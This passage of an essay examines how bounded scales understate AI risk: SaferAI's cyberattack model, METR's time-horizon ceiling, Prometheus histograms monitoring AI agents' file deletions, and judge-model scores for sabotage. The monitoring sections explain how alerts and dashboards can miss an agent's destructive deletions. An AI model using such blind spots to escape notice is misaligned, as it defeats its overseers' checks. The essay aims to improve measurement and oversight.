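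A closed range of dates can exaggerate a risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance that AI will reach some dangerous ability by 2035, a 35% chance that this will happen between 2035 and 2050, and a 30% chance that it will happen later or never. If the scale ends in 2050 and the software rescales the first two probabilities to total 100%, the chance by 2035 becomes 35/70, or 50%.

### Fixed ranges in a model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

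*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the research organization SaferAI that avoids treating percentiles as limits. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. For amounts such as damage, a program then looks for the minimum and maximum of the PERT distribution that best reproduce those answers.

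In the example above, matching the expert's 95th percentile would raise the maximum from $100 million to about $220 million. This is much better, but the expert still gives a 1.4% chance to losses above the new maximum, and those losses make up about a fifth of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions partly for "completely preventing unrealistic or impossible estimates". They acknowledge that the method probably underestimates total risk when extreme losses are important, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

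A model's list of attack routes is another fixed range. If an attacker has two independent routes into a system, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Such models normally include a "leak" term for routes that nobody listed. With a leak of 5%, the total would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 23%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and say so in a footnote.

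The method's first large application is Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which covers nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. These choices are reasonable for a forecast of the next year, but AI could make some of the dropped combinations realistic.

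Attacks that have never happened also cause an arithmetical problem, much like the one caused by a zero prior. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase due to AI still gives zero. The researchers give this example and note that such cases need estimates of absolute numbers instead of multipliers.

To save the experts' time, they also held a step at its baseline value if it already succeeded at least 85% of the time. AI could improve one such step by at most a factor of 1.18, from 85% to 100%. But an attack made up of five steps at 85% would succeed 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the time, and AI could more than double that.

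The study illustrates how much the width of a range matters. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine types of attack, and AI models playing the role of experts estimated its effect on the other eight. For espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the results suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 made the expected damage smaller than it would be without AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the AI models' prediction that the tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also found that the models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

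Narrowing the range can lower the expected damage, which is the mean of the estimate, even when the most likely value rises. With a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 100, the PERT mean is 109/6, or 18.2. If an estimator raises the most likely value to 3 but lowers the maximum to 40, the mean falls by about half, to 53/6, or 8.8.

The model's measure of AI ability also has an upper limit. Its highest setting is an AI system that can solve the hardest selected tasks in two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. In 2025 this setting described future systems, since the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. But Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The model gives all systems beyond the highest setting the same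 risk unless someone adds harder tasks.

These choices are easy to criticize because the researchers published them. The researchers also call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A decision-maker who sees only a chart of expected losses wouldn't know that the leak is zero or where the damage distribution ends, so those settings should appear beside the result.

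### Leaving room for outcomes outside the range

Bounded ranges are useful because they keep one careless answer from swamping everyone else's. If eight experts put the damage at $10 million and a ninth types $1 trillion by mistake, the average is about $111 billion. Even careful experts disagree widely about open-ended amounts. In the cyberattack study, their estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which the researchers suggest may simply be because a probability can't exceed 1. An unbounded distribution with a very heavy tail can also have an infinite mean, which is useless for setting a budget.

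The trouble comes from bounds that represent only what someone considered plausible, not from real limits such as the world's population.

A survey can keep its range and add an explicit remainder. It asks for the probability that the true value lies above the maximum and, if the expert can say, how large the value would then be on average. In the example of the $100 million limit, damage within the range contributes about $15.9 million to the expected total. If *L* is the average damage in the 5% of cases above the limit, the expected damage in millions of dollars is

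15.9 + 0.05 × *L*.

The total is $25.9 million if *L* is $200 million and about $516 million if *L* is $10 billion. An expert may not know which value is closer, but the formula shows decision-makers how much the total depends on *L*. If nobody will estimate *L*, the report can still give the 5% next to the expected damage within the range. Murray and colleagues' survey already collects most of the information needed, because experts report how confident they are in their ranges.

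The same approach works for lists. A scenario menu can include "something else", and a model of attack routes can give a nonzero probability to attacks by routes it doesn't list. Researchers can check whether the probability set aside for unlisted outcomes is large enough by looking at how often experts' past ranges were wrong. If experts' 90% ranges miss the true value 30% of the time, setting aside 10% is too little.

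Giving even a tiny probability to values outside the expected range lets a model learn from surprising evidence. In the example of the agent that failed 30 of 100 runs, suppose the designer had allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and had put the rest of the probability on the range from 0% to 10%. After the 100 runs, the wider possibility would have a probability of about 93%, and the estimated failure rate would be about 29% instead of 9.6%.

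## METR's time horizon and the limits of its task suite

The hardest task in a test limits what the test can measure. Epoch AI explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so their scores don't show which is better. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, converts test results into a length of time. The length of the tasks in the test limits what METR can measure, even though the time scale itself has no obvious maximum. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It also publishes data, code and its own doubts about the method, so outsiders can work out how this limit and other fixed choices affect the results.

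### From test results to a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. It isn't the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

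The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

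Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, within a token and time limit. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results:

*p* = s(*b*(log *h* − log *t*)), where s(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside s is zero and *p* is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*b*). An agent with *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

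To find *h* and *b*, a program looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. If an agent succeeded in a share *S* of its runs on a task, the program maximizes

*L* = Σ *w* × [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)],

where the sum runs over all tasks. The weight *w* is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

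### Why a few long tasks matter so much

The data determine *h* well if the suite has many tasks shorter than *h* and many longer than *h*. For the strongest agents, nearly all the tasks are shorter than *h*. The table shows the success rates that two different curves give.

| Task length | *h* = 12 hours, *b* = 0.8 | *h* = 24 hours, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 87% |
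| 2 hours | 81% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 75% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 56% |

For tasks of up to 2 hours, the curves never differ by more than 2 percentage points, although one horizon is twice the other, so results on those tasks hardly help distinguish them. At 16 hours the gap is 12 points, but only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, a success rate near 50% measured on five tasks has a 95% margin of error of 44 points. Reducing the margin to 12 points would take about 67 tasks.

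Running the same five tasks more often helps little, because the results tend to repeat. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. The standard curve would imply about 60% if the runs were independent.

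A handful of tasks can therefore move a horizon by hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench's five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 scored far higher than its predecessor on four of them, including one where the score rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores reflect real skill at this kind of optimization problem. The suite has few other long tasks to balance them.

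METR calculates its error bars by resampling. It draws task families at random, some more than once and some not at all, does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. If a draw misses the long tasks that an agent failed, the curve falls slowly and crosses 50% far beyond the end of the suite, which makes the intervals of strong models lopsided. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, so the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task.

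METR had anticipated the problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Within a month, METR published a result of roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

### The cropped error bar and the 16-hour warning

METR's public chart cut off the top of Opus 4.6's error bar. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, objected that this kept readers from seeing that the model might be as much as a year ahead of METR's trend. On Cotra's figures, the interval extends 54 hours above the estimate and only 7 below it, so the crop was on the side with most of the uncertainty. The post also called the intervals "egregious" and asked for many more long tasks.

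A METR researcher who posts as LawrenceC replied that the intervals were large but that differences between models were generally still significant. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the long tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy, every horizon comes out too high and the ranking stays the same. LawrenceC agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem and described the true horizon of Opus 4.6 as "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with the current suite. LawrenceC's only comment on the chart was that METR probably needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

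The reply defends METR's rankings well, but it doesn't help anyone comparing a horizon with a fixed threshold, because an error shared by all the models doesn't cancel out in that comparison.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR estimated the model's horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Because the interval extends well below 16 hours, that figure isn't a firm minimum, though it resembles a censored value. The interval's upper end is lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview had the higher estimate. Upper ends this far beyond the longest task depend on the shape of the curve and on which few tasks an agent failed, so they are a poor guide to which model could be more capable.

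If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, the interval for Mythos Preview would leave open whether it needed them. A dot at 16 hours on a chart suggests instead that it was far from needing them.

### A leftover penalty that raised strong models' horizons

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. Instead of maximizing *L*, as METR intended, the program had maximized

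*C* × *L* − *b*², with *C* = 10.

The term *b*² penalizes steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty to keep a fit from following random noise in a small data set, but Barry saw no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow.

For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks it usually completes. Suppose these results fix the curve at 80% success for 2-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is then 2 × 4^(1/*b*) hours, or 11.3 hours with a slope *b* of 0.8. If a penalty lowers the slope by a tenth, to 0.72, the horizon becomes 13.7 hours, which is 21% too high. For a weak model whose results fix the curve at 20% success for 2-minute tasks, the same change in slope makes the horizon 18% too low.

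According to Barry, removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's code still contains the term, but with *C* = 100,000 it has no practical effect. Unlike token budgets and most other fixed limits in AI evaluations, the penalty overstated capability, most of all for the strongest models, whose results matter most for safety decisions. METR's error bars couldn't have revealed the overstatement, because every resampled fit included the same penalty.

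The correction is small compared with the error bars and hardly affects the long-run trend. If the penalty made the first model's horizon 18% too low and the latest one's 21% too high, it would exaggerate the growth between them, from 2 seconds to 12 hours, by about half a doubling out of more than 14.

### How easy tasks add hours to a horizon

Barry also tested how much the shortest tasks affect the result by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

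This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts nearly 100% success on very short tasks, so even a rare failure there counts heavily against it. If the curve predicts 99.9%, one failed run contributes log 0.001, or −6.9, to the sum that the program maximizes, while a failure where it predicts 50% contributes only −0.7. Strong agents do occasionally fail trivial tasks. According to the critics' post, Opus 4.6 has a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of up to 4 minutes. To accommodate those failures, the program fits a shallower curve, which crosses 50% later than the steeper curve it could fit without them.

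A few failures on tasks that take a person minutes had thus added about 3 hours to the estimate. An agent that stopped making careless mistakes on such tasks would appear to have a shorter horizon. Among the models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop, probably because it was closest to the suite's upper limit and had the fewest long tasks to constrain its fitted curve.

Other curves avoid this problem. One of Barry's alternatives never predicts more than 99.5% success, and another uses the same slope for every model. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons for recent models by up to 35%. The shared-slope curve best predicted results on task families that Barry had left out of the fit, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. That is some evidence that the published 12 hours is too high, though the lower estimate is still inside the published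 interval.

### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4.

Random errors in task length raise the measured horizons of models near the top of the suite's range instead of canceling out. If a suite has many tasks that really take about 5 hours and few that take 20, some of the tasks listed at 20 hours will be 5-hour tasks that somebody overestimated. An agent that completes one of them gets credit for a 20-hour task.

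Barry checked the size of this effect in two ways. The simpler was to clip the task lengths at 8 hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. This suggests that a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths aren't responsible for the high results. It also shows how much the estimates depend on the curve, because a 10-hour horizon is an extrapolation from data that stop at 8 hours.

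The second method, SIMEX, first adds more noise to the task lengths and measures how the horizon changes. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by about 57% on average. Extending this trend back to noise-free data divides the horizon by the same factor and gives 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on this number. In individual simulations, the extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

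METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect. When someone gives up on a task after 10 hours, their completion time is censored, meaning it is known only to be more than 10 hours, but METR averages only the successful times. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours and a third gives up after 10. The two successes average 5 hours. If completion times follow an exponential distribution, the usual method for censored data estimates a mean of (4 + 6 + 10)/2 = 10 hours.

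*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyses METR's data with these failures counted, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left them out deliberately because, as its researcher Thomas Kwa explained in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), people often failed for irrelevant reasons. That is a fair reason to exclude someone who misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after an hour, but a weaker one to exclude someone who ran out of time, because the task would have taken that person at least as long as they spent on it.

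Some of these choices raise the published horizons and others lower them, so it isn't clear whether the horizons are too high or too low overall. ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time is much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task really takes 1.4 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also 1.4 times as long, and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that affects only the long tasks could change it. Kwa reports a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

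### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results from 26 models. They replaced log *t* in the formula with *f*(log *t*), where *f* is a curve that can bend but never fall, using the same *f* for every model.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both jumps look the same on METR's chart.

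To check the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their two statistical models predicted more accurately than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from older AI models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide, so the paper revises estimates of past progress more than the latest figures.

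Its warning about longer tasks matters more for the ceiling. The straight line fits reasonably well up to about 30 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must continue. For example, a model with *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 0.6 would succeed at 20% of 120-hour tasks if the line continues, 50% if difficulty stops rising at 12 hours, and 6% if difficulty rises twice as fast from there. We can't tell which of these is right from a suite that ends at 30 hours, even with narrower error bars.

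### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November, METR released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

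METR now puts the time horizon's doubling time at 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase per year. In January, Kwa put the long-run doubling time at 6 to 7 months, or a three- to fourfold increase per year. At the faster rate, making the longest task ten times longer lets the suite measure new models for only about one extra year.

Timing people on tasks that long is also hard. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task. For a 300-hour task, four attempts would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. The new lengths are estimates, and if they are as uncertain as Barry found the old estimates to be, a task listed at 100 hours could easily take 25 or 400.

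Money doesn't solve the whole problem, because models can improve faster than people can write tests. LawrenceC gave the example of MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR built with Epoch AI. Models had apparently begun to saturate it before it was finished. In one task, Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology program, a job that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks, well beyond the model's measured horizon of 12 hours. This is only one very well-specified task, but it fits the view that METR's suite was no longer measuring what the strongest models could do on the kinds of work they do best. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in March that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks able to measure true horizons through the end of 2026.

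Work that depends on judgment is even harder to measure, because no program can score it. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, though they graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

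A fast doubling time on tasks that a program can score may therefore overstate progress on tasks like these. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. This limit is easy to confuse with the limit on task length. The tasks in the old suite were too short to show how good the strongest models were at well-defined software work. Separately, a high score on such work is weak evidence of how well a model chooses a research direction.

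### What METR gained by reporting the limit

Without the warning on METR's page, readers could have missed the limit and taken 16 hours for Mythos Preview as an ordinary measurement, or seen a similar figure for a later model as a sign that progress had stalled. METR's public data also let outsiders test choices that the error bars don't account for. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to find the flat stretch, and ErnestScribbler used it to find the effect of failed human attempts. Barry's note tested such choices from inside METR, and most of its results lowered figures that had brought METR a great deal of attention.

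But disclosure couldn't replace the missing measurements. When Nguyen and Fithian wrote their paper in October, Mythos Preview was still the last point on the chart. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR attributes such gaps partly to limited capacity and publishes only estimates it has confidence in. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled between the warning in May and the update in November.

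During that gap, METR had to judge new models in other ways. In September it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. The conclusion rested mainly on one task, in which an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. This may well be better evidence than a time horizon from a saturated suite, but outsiders can't recalculate the result as they could the time horizons.

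If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the listed times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the published data and has asked METR for the records needed to do so.

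## Fixed scales in monitors and dashboards

METR warned its readers that its test suite had run out of long tasks. A monitor can also reach the top of its scale, but its dashboard usually keeps showing ordinary-looking numbers without a warning.

### How a monitor estimates a percentile

People who run large systems often watch the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of measurements don't exceed, because an average dilutes the worst cases. To save space, many monitors calculate it from a histogram instead of the individual measurements. A histogram counts the measurements that fall into each of several ranges, or buckets.

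In Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, a programmer chooses the bucket limits of a "classic" histogram in advance. The last bucket has no upper limit. A monitor could use this kind of histogram to record how many files AI agents delete per session.

| Files deleted | Sessions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 to 10 | 200 | 900 |
| 11 to 50 | 60 | 960 |
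| 51 to 100 | 20 | 980 |
| More than 100 | 20 | 1,000 |

Prometheus finds the bucket that contains the percentile and assumes that the measurements in it are evenly spread. If the bucket runs from *a* to *b* and holds *n* of the *N* measurements, with *c* measurements below it, the estimate for a share *q* of the measurements is

*a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*qN* − *c*)/*n*.

For the 95th percentile, this gives 10 + 40 × (950 − 900)/60, or about 43 files.

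The formula fails in the last bucket, where *b* is infinite. According to its *Query functions* page, Prometheus then returns the upper limit of the bucket below. The 99th percentile lies among the top 20 sessions, so Prometheus reports 100, whether the true figure is 150 or 150,000. It also reports 100 for the maximum. An alert set for a 99th percentile above 500 will never go off.

Prometheus also stores the sum of all measurements, which the buckets don't limit. Suppose the 980 ordinary sessions deleted 4,000 files in total. If the other 20 deleted 150 files each, the average over all 1,000 sessions is 7. If they deleted 150,000 each, the average is 3,004, about 30 times the reported 99th percentile. Asserts' *Why My P99 < Average* explains the same effect for slow web requests. An average above the 99th percentile is worth investigating because it means either that the percentile has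 reached the top of its scale or that fewer than 1% of the measurements are enormous.

Readers can also use the sum to estimate how many files the sessions in the last bucket deleted. The sessions in the other buckets can't have deleted more than 700 × 1 + 200 × 10 + 60 × 50 + 20 × 100 = 7,700 files. If the total is 3,004,000, the 20 sessions in the last bucket deleted at least 2,996,300, an average of about 149,800 each. Readers can't tell from the sum whether those 20 sessions did similar damage or one did nearly all of it.

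Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries* recommends a newer type, the native histogram, which creates buckets as values arrive and covers the whole range of numbers the program can store. In the documentation's example, each bucket's upper limit is about 9% above its lower one, so an estimate of 150,000 would be off by no more than about 9%. But few monitoring libraries support native histograms yet. Fixed buckets also have the advantage that a limit set at a threshold gives an exact count of the cases beyond it, so the example dashboard could correctly report that 20 sessions deleted more than 100 files.

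Default limits matter because many programmers keep them. OpenTelemetry, a project that standardizes monitoring data, recommends buckets for AI systems in its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*. The limits for token use rise to 67,108,864 per operation, more than enough for a single request to a model. The limits for duration end at 81.92 seconds. That suits a chatbot's reply, but an agent's step that takes two minutes falls in the same bucket as one that takes two hours.

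### Missing readings and long averages

If a histogram has no measurements for some period, Prometheus returns "NaN" (not a number) for the percentile, and the dashboard's designer has to decide what to draw. A gap is accurate, but if zero is the best possible result, drawing zero makes the system look perfectly safe when the monitor is broken. Filling in zeros also lowers averages. If a monitor records 10 unauthorized deletions an hour for 18 hours and then fails for 6, filling in zeros lowers the day's average from 10 an hour to 7.5.

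An alert can also miss an event when a counter has no initial zero reading. Prometheus calculates an increase by comparing readings. Suppose a program creates its counter of deleted databases only when an agent first deletes one. The first reading is then 1, with no earlier 0 to compare it with, so Prometheus normally detects no increase and an alert based on the increase does not fire. Missing the first event does little harm when events are common, but a rare disaster may happen only once. Programmers can prevent this by having the counter report zero from the start.

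Missing buckets are harder to notice. Suppose a dashboard shows the share of sessions with at most 100 deletions, and only some of the company's servers have a bucket limit at 100. With classic histograms, Prometheus returns an incomplete result and gives no warning.

A long averaging window can make an extreme event look normal. If an agent deletes 6,000 files in one minute and none before or after, the average deletion rate over a long window may be low enough to hide the spike.

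| Averaging window | Deletions per minute |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 100 |
| 24 hours | 4.2 |

An alert set at 200 deletions per minute goes off only with the shortest window. Averaging is still useful because many alert rules require a value to stay above the threshold for several minutes, and any brief dip restarts the wait. The Prometheus documentation therefore recommends averaged rates for alerts instead of rates based on the last two readings. For irreversible damage, a total works better than a rate, since the day's total is 6,000 however quickly the agent deleted the files.

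Averaging percentiles from several servers is another common mistake, and the Prometheus documentation calls the results "statistically nonsensical". Suppose ten servers handle equal numbers of sessions. On nine of them every session deletes 2 files, and on the tenth every session deletes 1,000. The average of the ten 95th percentiles is 101.8, but a tenth of all sessions delete 1,000 files, so the true 95th percentile is 1,000.

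### Axis limits and colours

A chart whose axis stops at 100 shows 150 and 150,000 at the same height, or leaves both out. METR's chart cut off Opus 4.6's error bar in this way. Similarly, a panel that turns red at 100 shows the same red at 150,000.

Heat maps can make an extreme case almost invisible. On a typical heat map of a histogram, each column is a period of time, each row is a bucket, and the colour shows how many sessions fell into that bucket. One session that deletes 150,000 files adds a single count to the top row, so its cell gets the faintest colour on the chart, while the hundreds of harmless sessions get the strongest colours.

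Designers fix the axis so that people can compare today with yesterday at a glance. If the axis adjusts automatically, one reading of 150,000 flattens everything else and hides a rise from 5 to 50. A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, covers 1 to 1,000,000 in six equal steps, but it needs a special place for zero, and inexperienced readers may mistake a tenfold jump for a small one. Printing the period's highest value beside the chart is simpler, provided the value comes from the original measurements and not from a histogram that stops at 100.

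### What a score of 10 leaves out

Some safety results are on a fixed scale from the start because a judge model assigns scores within a set range. Petri, an open-source tool, runs conversations between an auditor model and the model under test. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

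One of Petri's dimensions is whether the model did something concretely concerning or dangerous. A model that deletes a colleague's files and one that wipes a hospital's backups could both score 10. The judge also writes a justification that cites specific messages, so readers can see the difference in the record but not in the average score.

A threshold removes more detail. Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, such as sabotage. Its main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Suppose two models each have 100 conversations, of which 90 score 1. The other ten score 7 for one model and 10 for the other. Both models get a result of 10%. Bloom can also report the average score, but the two averages are close, at 1.6 and 1.9.

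Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's scores with people's scores for 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's scores, where 1 would mean the same order. They also grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found the best agreement in the low and high groups. This is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a behaviour is present, but weaker evidence that it can tell a 7 from a 10, since both are in the high group.

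Other scales measure harm more directly, but their top level still has no upper limit. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents that work with files and other office tools, scores each run from 0 to 10. A dangerous action with limited impact scores 5 or 6, and confirmed data theft or destruction scores 9. A 10 requires a completed chain of several harmful steps "with major impact", and a chain with a thousand times more impact would also score 10. The benchmark's charts show average scores, and averaging gives the step from 9 to 10 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2.

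*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids adding such levels together. It grades medical advice from 0 to 5, where suggesting a saline rinse scores 1 and telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5. If a response has several kinds of risk, the paper reports the highest grade and the number of kinds, so five minor problems can't score higher than one catastrophic one. But catastrophic advice gets the same 5 whether a chatbot gives it to one patient or a million.

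### How judge models use the scale

Judge models often use only a small part of the scale they are given. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own answers from 0 to 5 and gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. Many of the answers were correct mathematics or code, so a good judge would also have given many top scores. Still, the scores can't rank the answers that received a 5 against one another.

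Kim and colleagues then changed only the scale. With a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common score was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of evaluations. As a percentage of the range, 7.0 is 80, while the most common score on the 0-to-5 scale is 100. The judge seems to give round numbers near the top of whatever range is set. Telling it to give the stated maximum to a fully correct answer reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. On mathematics problems, that share fell from 64.8% to 3.2%, but on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

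Bunching near the top is more serious when a high score means "safe". *EMPATH* (2026) tests chatbots that offer emotional support. Its judge mostly gave scores from 8 to 10, averaging 8.49 over 57 conversations. When the researchers replaced the general score with a strict list of yes-or-no criteria, clear passes rose to 10 and scores for doubtful conversations fell sharply. The general score had hidden a difference that the judge detected when given narrower questions.

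A finer scale reduces ties but doesn't always improve the ranking. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the answers in each pair one at a time, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. The table shows the results for Llama 70B.

| | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer scores higher | 50.1% | 61.2% |
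| Tie | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Preferred answer scores lower | 7.4% | 11.7% |

About 70% of the ties that disappeared became correct rankings, and the rest became errors. Girrbach and colleagues also tried averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives 9 a probability of 60% and 10 a probability of 40%, the weighted score is 9.4. If the other 40% is on 8 instead, the weighted score is 8.6. A plain rating would most likely be 9 in both cases. Weighted scores and a similar method raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, but a weighted score still can't exceed 10.

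Models differ in how they use the same scale, so a dashboard's scores can change when somebody replaces the judge model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from Qwen models clustered near 10, while scores from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were more spread out. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5, on a scale that allowed half points. Its written reasons were coherent, so the fault lay in how it used the scale.

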